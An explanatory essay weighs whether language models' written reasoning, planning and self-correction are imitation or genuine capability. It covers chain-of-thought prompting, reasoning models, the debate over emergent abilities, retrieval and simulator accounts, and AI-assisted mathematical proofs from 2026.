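# Reasoning, planning and learning from feedback in prompted language models: imitation or capability?

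## How a model trained on text comes to write out thinking

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of human writing to continue text. When a user asks it to solve a puzzle, it often writes out what looks like a train of thought before it answers. It will also plan how to reach a goal, and revise an answer when the user objects. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this behaviour. Some think it copies the surface of human reasoning. Others think that models have acquired a working ability by imitating people, and still others point out that people rely on familiar patterns too. All of them start from the same facts about how models produce the text.

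### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many candidates after "My favourite colour is". The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network on the longer text, so a paragraph of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. The program can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), which can produce different answers to the same question.

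The probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of numbers set during training. The network predicts each token of a human text from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. A model with only this training is called a base model. Most models in public use have been trained further, usually on examples of instructions carried out well and on people's ratings of answers.

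*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a model's weights stay fixed once it is in use, and that most models have no long-term memory they can edit. So only the prompt and chance in the sampling can change what the model does. The prompt is the text the model has to continue, and in a conversation it includes everything the user and the model itself have written so far.

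### Examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given the lines "cheese: fromage", "bread: pain" and "milk:", a capable model continues with "lait" without being told to translate. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They compared prompts containing an instruction alone (zero-shot), one solved example (one-shot) and as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The gap between the conditions was often wider in larger models.

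Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the prompt changes the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. The experiment did not establish that GPT-3 learned a new task, because its training text included plenty of French and the examples may only have indicated which familiar task to carry out. Brown and colleagues said in a footnote that their terms were meant to be neutral about whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises an old one. Distinguishing the two requires a task that the training text cannot have contained, and much of the later research consists of attempts to build one.

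### Writing out the steps

Early models were poor at arithmetic with several steps. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributed this partly to the network's design. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, however hard the question. The paper proposed a "scratchpad", a stretch of text where the model writes intermediate results before it answers. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and only then gives 86. The network reads each written result when it produces the next token, so the scratchpad provides memory as well as extra computation. With four solved examples in the prompt, a model of 137 billion weights evaluated 8.8% of a set of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it used a scratchpad.

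Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea in ordinary language. They put eight word problems in the prompt, each with a solution written out in sentences, and called the intermediate steps a chain of thought. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only the answers. When they included worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

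The same paper reports two controls that narrow down why this helps. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra tokens without any content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both scored about the same as answering with no steps. For these models, the steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly.

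A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems. On GSM8K, the phrase alone raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion weights, from 12.5% to 43.0%, compared with 56.9% with worked examples. The phrase did not generally improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

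The prompt contained no example to copy, so the model must have learned to work in steps during training. Imitation easily explains this habit, since in human writing a phrase like "Let's think step by step" tends to come before a worked solution. It is harder to explain by imitation why the steps were so often right for problems with new numbers, and people who disagree about these models disagree largely over this point.

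### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before answering, without any special phrase in the prompt. Willison described it in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as an extension of the "think step by step" trick. The difference is that OpenAI, according to its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the model's chain of thought more productive.

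OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published many more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers trained a version called R1-Zero from a base model without showing it any reasoning that people had written for the purpose. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, the reward came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether program code ran correctly and whether the output followed a required layout. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training adjusted its weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero became good at reasoning problems, and its written reasoning came to include checking and backtracking.

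R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of thinking in a conversational, humanlike style and trained the released model, R1, on them before further reinforcement learning. R1's reasoning therefore sounds human partly because it was deliberately trained to imitate that style, while R1-Zero got its skill from a reward that took no account of sounding human. This comparison doesn't fully separate imitation from learning through reward, because the base model had already absorbed a great deal of human reasoning. Press reports also suggested that DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models. Its researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). One referee,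 Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, praised the openness but thought it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread quickly. The sample in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) includes no papers on it from before 2024, 8 from 2024 and 20 from 2025. Leading models now routinely write out their reasoning, and people call them reasoning models.

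### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers often call these abilities "emergent", a word they use in two senses. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) uses it only to mean that nobody explicitly trained the model for the behaviour. In-context learning in GPT-3 fits that description. The contested sense comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones. The paper gathers dozens of cases. In a typical one, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% in a model with 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, according to figures that *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci,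 2025) takes from earlier work. Chain-of-thought prompting began to help only at around 100 billion weights. Such jumps can suggest that something new switches on inside the network at a certain size.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a more mundane explanation. If an answer needs ten steps, each step is independently correct with probability p, and only a fully correct answer earns credit, the chance of credit is p¹⁰.

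| Chance that one step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would almost certainly score zero and seem to lack the ability altogether, so steady improvement in per-step accuracy looks like a sudden gain in ability.

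Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens each answer was away from the correct one, the jumps became gradual slopes. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues added that large models might still have emergent abilities of other kinds.

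Their formula is an approximation, as they acknowledged, because steps in real reasoning are not independent and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. The choice of a gentler score can also be questioned, because such a score can treat a large error as a small one. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 to the sum 4237 + 5487 is only one token away from the correct answer but off by 7,000. Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct option, which allows partial credit. Performance still began to rise sharply only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

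Chance in training also affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports training many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Near the critical size, the copies fell into two clusters, those that had mastered the task and those that had not, and the clusters remained under a continuous score. According to a survey by Berti and colleagues, the share of successful copies rose smoothly with size, so a single series of models could show a jump or a gradual rise depending on chance. The survey also describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 public models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. That result is limited because pooling models with different designs and training data could smooth over jumps within any one family.

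All-or-nothing scoring thus explains many of the published jumps but not all of them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. How this dispute is resolved matters a good deal for forecasting, but less for understanding the nature of the ability. A model that climbs gradually to 90% on ten-step problems can solve them as well as one that reaches 90% suddenly, and either could have done it by memorising. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that a curve of scores cannot establish emergence, and that researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that accounts for the behaviour.

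### Terms that a test can settle

One usable definition of "reasoning", among many, is drawing conclusions that follow from the information given. A tester can check for it by changing a problem's names, numbers or wording while keeping its structure. A model that still succeeds after such changes has a capability in a sense that matters in practice, while one that succeeds only with the familiar wording was matching surface patterns.

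Planning means producing a series of actions that leads from a stated situation to a stated goal within stated limits. Researchers can test a plan by carrying it out or by checking that each action is possible when its turn comes. Learning from feedback means doing better on a later attempt because of information about an earlier one. To test for it, researchers need to compare attempts made after feedback with plain retries, since a model that samples its answers will sometimes succeed the second time by luck.

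This behaviour is "free-form" when the model works in open text, with no fixed answer format and no built-in search procedure, such as a chess program's code for trying out moves and comparing the results. Free-form answers are closer to how people use the models, but harder to score. In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) asked people and GPT-3 for written plans for goals such as getting a sofa onto a roof, then banned the nouns that people had used most and asked again. Other people rated the plans without knowing who had written them, and GPT-3's ratings fell further than the human ones. The ban was a clever way to block stock answers, but the raters judged how good the plans sounded, and no one tested whether they worked.

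### Success, process and likeness to people

People who argue about these models often treat three questions as one: whether a model succeeds, by what process it does so, and whether that process resembles a person's. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly by a process that engineers understand completely and that is nothing like a child's. A language model's process is harder to determine. The answer 9 to the apple problem could come from a subtraction and an addition, or from memory of a nearly identical problem. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in correct answers, they found that two had reached them by faulty reasoning.

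Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with people and animals, whose abilities they also have to infer from behaviour. Drawing on that experience, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) caution in *Machine Psychology* that success proves an ability only if the experiment has controls that exclude other explanations, and that failure does not prove the ability is missing. A tired accountant, for example, can get a sum wrong and still know how to add. The second caution rests on the distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion.

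Language models provide examples of the gap. One model solved 17.7% of the MultiArith problems, and 78.7% when a single phrase was added to the prompt. Nye and colleagues asked a model to trace short computer programs and report the final value under the name "output", but it kept using the program's own name for the variable. It scored about zero under strict marking and 26.5% when they accepted the other name.

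The distinction can also make a belief impossible to disprove, because a defender of the models can blame any failure on the prompt and a critic can attribute any success to memory. Experimenters can limit this by fixing the prompt and scoring rule in advance, using problems too new to have been in the training text, and giving people and models the same instructions when comparing them.

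## The view that models reproduce only the surface of human reasoning

Some researchers hold that language models produce text that looks like reasoning without doing any. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that puts words together by probability, with no grasp of what they mean. People who hold this view today argue that a right answer or a well-written series of steps doesn't show that the model worked anything out, though they seldom deny that models give useful answers.

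### The argument from the training text

Models learn to predict human text, which is full of the results of reasoning, such as proofs, diagnoses and plans. A model can therefore learn to produce such text without doing the reasoning behind it, much as a student can recite a proof without understanding it.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, apply this argument to abduction, the inference from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. In a stronger form, called inference to the best explanation, the reasoner compares several causes and accepts the one that best accounts for the facts. Floridi and colleagues imagine asking a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The answer includes a weak battery and thickened oil as possible causes and ends, "Based on your description,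 the battery is the most likely explanation."

That reads like a mechanic weighing two hypotheses. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which cold mornings often appear with weak batteries and people often finish by naming the most likely cause. The closing sentence fits their reading fairly well, since the question gave no details beyond the cold. But they invented the exchange as an illustration, so it clarifies their view but isn't evidence for it. They add that scientists propose explanations and then test them, while a model on its own only proposes them. It will therefore tend to offer an explanation even when the honest response is that more information is needed.

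Critics of this view mostly accept that a model could match the results of reasoning without the process, but they dispute that models actually do this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Arithmetic makes this plausible. There are about 8 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, and nobody has written out all the sums, so a model that reliably adds pairs it has never seen must be doing something that amounts to adding. Floridi and colleagues allow that models recombine known pieces in new ways, but they prefer to call this statistical inference. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call this recombination and partly about the factual question of how far it extends.

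Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that models learned by imitation and lack common sense. They argue that imitating the process of reasoning can still be a way of reasoning, because a reasoning model uses its own text to try out approaches, find errors and correct them. Simulated addition, for example, still gives a real sum. Their argument is strongest if the model actually uses the written steps in the way it appears to. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues more cautiously that the steps help produce the answer but do not faithfully explain the computation behind it.

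### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, the referee who urged caution about DeepSeek's R1, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that models perform "universal approximate retrieval" instead of reasoning. Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model generates a likely continuation word by word. It mixes fragments of many texts and cannot guarantee an accurate copy of any of them. Kambhampati thinks this explains both why models give answers that seem original and why they invent facts.

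Kambhampati compares testing models to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about the first candidate who had to answer it, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a model can be trained on all of them. To separate memory from planning, his group changed the names of the objects and actions in planning puzzles but kept the logic the same. GPT-4's scores collapsed, although conventional planning programs have no trouble with such changes. This is good evidence that GPT-4, a model from 2023, relied on familiar names, but it doesn't establish that every model trained on text must do so.

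Kambhampati also offers an explanation for why models can seem to plan when they don't. A planner needs to know what actions are available and what each requires, and then fit them together so that they don't interfere with one another. Models supply the knowledge well, so their plans can look complete to someone who will never carry them out, even when the steps conflict. A model's wedding plan, for example, might have the caterers arrive an hour before the hall opens.

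On the retrieval account, a model gains nothing when an answer is easier to check than to produce, because it retrieves a verdict instead of working it out. Many researchers expected models to improve by criticising their own answers, since checking is usually easier than solving, as with a sudoku. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Criticising its own work made its results worse, because it passed over correct colourings that it had already found.

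The proposed remedy, LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with outside checkers. The model suggests a plan, separate programs test it against the rules and report any errors, and the model tries again. A plan that passes is correct by the checkers' rules, but the system can only find plans that the model suggests.

Kambhampati warns against having a person informally check the model's answers. Someone who knows the answer and keeps asking for another try may unintentionally steer the model towards it. He likens this to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces.

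### When training rewards correct answers

The argument from the training text fits reasoning models less well, because reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers, not for resembling human writing. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) still applies the surface view to them. According to its outline, reasoning models generate many candidate chains of thought and use a learned rule of thumb to pick the most plausible, so they still only mimic the desired output. This describes DeepSeek's R1 poorly, because its reward on problems with checkable answers did not depend on plausibility and it can answer with a single chain of thought.

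Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that training builds an outside checker's verdicts into a model's weights, so that the model does some of the checker's work itself. They regard it as beyond dispute that writing intermediate tokens improves performance, but they deny that users can rely on the tokens to mean what they seem to mean. They suggest that when a model writes "hmm" or "aha", it may be imitating people who write out their thoughts.

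A model trained on a checker's verdicts may be doing more than retrieving. Kambhampati wrote in 2024 that extra training on solved planning problems merely turns planning into a memory task. He is right in an important sense if the model fails as soon as the problems change. But if it can solve new problems that use new names, "memory" is a label for an ability and explains little about how the model succeeds.

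### Imitation and innovation

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, approach the question from child psychology. They distinguish imitation, which passes on existing knowledge or skills, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through interacting with the world. They see language models as powerful tools for imitation, more like writing or a library than an intelligent agent.

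One of their tasks was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. Children and adults usually chose the useful object, and the models did so less often. The models' training data presumably included plenty about the shape of teapots, so they seem to have had the information but failed to use it. The subtitle describes what children can do that models cannot "(yet)", and the models in the study are now several generations old.

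In her 2026 essay, Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, says the comparison with libraries may suit AI better than the comparison with an individual mind. She points out that people learn by acting on the world and caring what happens, while a language model learns by predicting text. She describes the result as "jagged intelligence", excellent on some problems and surprisingly bad on others that a person would consider similar. GPT-4, for example, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training text ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, so memorisation must have contributed a good deal to the earlier score. Although Sutskever is confident that models understand the world, he agrees that they generalise much worse than people.

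In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell used the phrase "performance without competence" to describe a student who has memorised a textbook solution but cannot solve a slightly different problem. She said that models can write a coherent short story and then fail in strange ways when asked about it. But she expects that they contain computations researchers have yet to find, and in her essay she concludes only that any internal models of the world they have are "not like ours". This claim is weaker than the parrot metaphor and easier to defend.

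The interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, challenged Mitchell with an AI model's recent solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model combined two parts of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell called such a combination creative. She also recalled an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat, which generated hundreds of combinations, most of them junk, and needed a person to pick out the good ones. She did not know how much of the new result came about in a similar way.

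A model that solves an open problem cannot have recalled the solution from its training text, though it could have combined stored methods on a very large scale. Even so, the result was new knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only pass on what people already know. Mathematics may be a special case, because so much of it is written down and a proof can be checked without observing the world.

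### A fixed amount of work per token

In their 2024 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues also argue, without relying on test scores, that a system that takes constant time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is the yes-or-no question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, the standard formal language for reasoning about "all" and "some". If the theorem follows, a program that searches for proofs will eventually find one. If it doesn't, the search may never end, and no program can detect every such case, so there is no limit on how long the question may take to answer. A model that answers in one word uses the same number of layers however long the shortest proof is.

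The argument is sound for one-word answers, and theorists have made it precise. The network does somewhat more work per token when the prompt is longer, because it uses all the earlier tokens, but the number of sequential steps stays fixed. Suppose a model must give the final order of five cups after a long sequence of swaps. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no single transformer (the network design behind nearly all large language models) can answer immediately and be right for sequences of every length.

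The reply is that a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap in a scratchpad. A network with 100 layers performs about 100 steps in sequence before a one-word answer, but up to a million if it writes 10,000 tokens first. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that this makes a difference in principle. Kempt and Lavie report that transformers with a chain of thought can solve every problem that transformers without one can, as well as others.

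How much transformers gain depends on the length of the chain. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, they can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the five cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for efficiency. The last two results assume a slightly modified network.

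Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the reply in a footnote, objecting that step-by-step prompts or training change the original prompt or training. This objection was somewhat persuasive when users had to supply worked examples, but it is much less so for models that write out their steps unasked. Their logic example is also weaker than it looks, since no computer can settle every such question either. However, the theorems only show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and real models can only process a limited amount of text at once.

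So it matters whether models do more work on harder problems. In an experiment described in their later paper, Kambhampati and colleagues trained a transformer on complicated mazes, together with the steps that a standard search program took to solve them. They then gave it an open grid with no walls, which the search program would have solved with very little work. The model failed, often after writing until it reached its length limit. Its output was longer for harder mazes only when they resembled those in its training. Because the model was trained only on mazes, the experiment is a reason for caution in interpreting long chains of thought, not a measurement of general-purpose models.

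### What the view predicts

If models reproduce only the surface of human reasoning, changing the names or wording of a problem should sharply lower their accuracy even when its structure stays the same. People also make more mistakes when the wording is strange, so the size of the drop matters, and the fairest tests give people the altered problems too.

On this view, models should also fail on versions that are longer or harder than those in the training text. But a decline in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because small errors add up over many steps. A model that is 99% accurate at each step, with independent errors, gets all hundred steps of a problem right only 37% of the time. The evidence is stronger if accuracy falls faster than accumulated errors would explain, or if it depends on how common a problem is in writing and not on how many steps it takes. Disputes over altered analogies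 and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs, involve the same difficulty.

The view predicts that models will fail on wholly unfamiliar tasks, but it is hard to know what is unfamiliar to a model. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she didn't know how to talk about transfer to new domains "when something's been trained on everything", especially in mathematics. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using problems that are newer than the training text or built from random parts.

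When a model outperforms people, Floridi and colleagues reply that its training data may have contained many similar examples. This suspicion is reasonable when the test is famous, but only new problems can show whether it is right. They also expect models' explanations to become harder to distinguish from people's as the imitation improves. If they are right, researchers will eventually be unable to tell imitation from capability by looking at answers alone, and will have to examine what happens inside the network.

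## The view that imitation has produced a working capability

Other researchers agree that language models learned by imitating people, but conclude that this imitation has produced a working capability. Someone who imitates French speakers well enough to hold conversations that nobody could have rehearsed can speak French. By the same logic, a model that correctly continues human reasoning on new problems must be carrying out the reasoning or an equivalent process.

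### From prediction to computation

Suppose a text contains "348 × 27 =" and a model has to predict what comes next. If this product appeared in its training data, it can repeat the answer. Otherwise it needs a procedure for calculating 9,396 from the two numbers. The one taught in schools multiplies 348 by 20 to get 6,960 and by 7 to get 2,436, then adds the results.

Training can push a network towards such a procedure gradually. Suppose each digit is one token and the network has learned only that the answer has four digits. If it guesses at random, each correct digit gets a probability of 0.1, and the total loss is 9.2. Rounding 348 to 350 puts the answer near 9,450, which gives the first digit, and 8 × 7 = 56 gives the last. These two shortcuts halve the loss to 4.6. To bring the loss close to zero, the network must also get the middle digits right, which depend on carrying.

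A large network could memorise all 81,000 products of a three-digit and a two-digit number if its training text contained them. But a table of products grows a hundredfold with each digit added to both numbers. For two ten-digit numbers, it would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, over a million times the number of tokens in the largest published training sets. Long multiplication takes only 6 single-digit multiplications in the first case and 100 in the second.

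To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its three-digit sums, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the test problems and found only 17. Some of the model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in following a procedure rather than in recalling a table. Yet the same model got only about 29% of two-digit multiplications right. Predicting text perfectly would require the ability to multiply, but training may not produce that ability, because products make up a tiny share of human text and a model can predict the rest well without knowing how to multiply.

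The argument also assumes that a model can't predict the text well by using a shortcut. Sutskever's example is a detective novel that ends by naming the murderer. A model could predict the name by following the clues, but it might also do so by learning that the culprit is often the least likely suspect. The case that models compute their answers is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming, where answers are exact and such shortcuts soon fail.

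Predicting text can require more skill than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). An author can multiply 83 by 97 and then write "8,051 = 83 × 97", but a model predicting that text from left to right has to find the factors of 8,051. Training can therefore reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the training text.

### Simulating a writer who reasons

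Even if a model does reason, one can still ask whose reasoning it is. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, pointed out in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that the training text comes from many people with conflicting beliefs and aims. A model trained on all of it has no single set of beliefs, but it can predict a passage better by inferring what its author believes and wants. In a toy experiment, Andreas trained a small network on statements by invented authors with conflicting beliefs. The network learned to continue each passage in line with its author's beliefs.

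*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a chess player's brain, but nobody would say that the laws play chess. Similarly, janus distinguishes the model (the simulator) from the characters whose words it produces (the simulacra). On this view, when a prompt reads like the opening of a careful mathematician's proof, the model predicts what the mathematician would write next, and the reasoning belongs to the simulated mathematician.

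Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe chatbots in a similar way in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They add that a model keeps many possible characters open rather than settling on one at the start, and the conversation narrows them down. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. A person playing fairly would keep one object in mind throughout, but if the user gives up and asks the model for the answer several times from the same point, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies.

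This account and the claim that the model itself reasons make different predictions about reliability. A reasoner tries to get the answer right, while a simulator should reproduce a careless writer as faithfully as a careful one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported something like this in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it otherwise could, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap was wider in larger models, as one would expect if they were better at imitating the author. The result isn't conclusive, though, because people also make more mistakes when they build on faulty code.

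The two claims are harder to tell apart when a model does better than any writer it could have learned from. A defender of the simulation account can say that the model is simulating a mathematician who is better than any who has lived, and no answer the model gives could refute that. The remaining disagreement is about whether to credit the model or the character. This hardly matters for the question of ability, because something has to find the proof before the character can write it down.

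### Proofs that did not exist to be retrieved

A model that could only do what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval should have great trouble with problems that nobody has solved before. In 2026, AI systems solved many such problems, and three cases show how differently people and models can divide the work.

The first is the unit distance problem, which Strogatz raised with Mitchell. Erdős showed in 1946 that n points in a suitably scaled grid can have n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs exactly one unit apart, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

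OpenAI (2026) described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added software to search through proof strategies. Its staff chose the problem as part of a collection of problems posed by Erdős. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex (now the name of an OpenAI coding agent) to improve the write-up. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter, more general version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line translation of the argument for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The translation takes two older theorems as given, and the translators compared both with the published statements by hand.

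The model's main idea was not an obvious next step. Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The natural way to generalise it is to choose a richer number system and take more and more of its points. Sawin explains that this gives essentially the same result for every system, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead kept the size of the points within a fixed limit and made the number system more and more complicated. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who commented on the proof, had thought of doing this when he once looked for a counterexample, but he considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

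The second case concerns quantum computers. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that, if a certain conjecture about polynomials is true, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits by reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer needs. The conjecture is that if a polynomial in 0/1 variables always has a value between 0 and 1, and that value varies appreciably, then flipping some single variable must change it by a noticeable amount on average, however many variables there are.

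In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that PSI's research system, running instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Staff then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. The final version was verified in Lean. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson said he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts have written their own exposition.

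The third case is an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Given a network in which each link has a weight, the task is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time was almost proportional to the size of the network, and another whose running time was proportional but which relied on random choices. For decades they had looked for a method that ran in proportional time without randomness. In late November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026).

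The three used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort settings. In a passage quoted in Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

Many parts of these new solutions came from earlier work. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients of the unit distance proof to earlier papers in number theory, and PSI names earlier mathematicians whose ideas its proof builds on. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the commentators on the unit distance result, thinks that a group of experts with the right mix of knowledge would also have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one. If such work counts as retrieval and recombination, so does much of what mathematicians do.

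### Generating candidates and checking them

Critics have a better reply than to say that the model retrieved its answer. A process can produce new results without anything like human reasoning, by generating many candidates and keeping those that pass a test. Natural selection produced the eye in this way. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success and a checker can recognise a correct answer, 300 independent attempts will find one about 95% of the time.

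This works only if the candidates are good, though. A 1,000-word proof with two plausible choices for each word could be written in about 10³⁰¹ ways, so a checker would have practically no chance of finding a correct proof among candidates picked at random. Most of the achievement must lie in raising the chance of success from practically nothing to 1%. The reply therefore weakens the idea of a single brilliant insight more than the idea that the model has mathematical ability.

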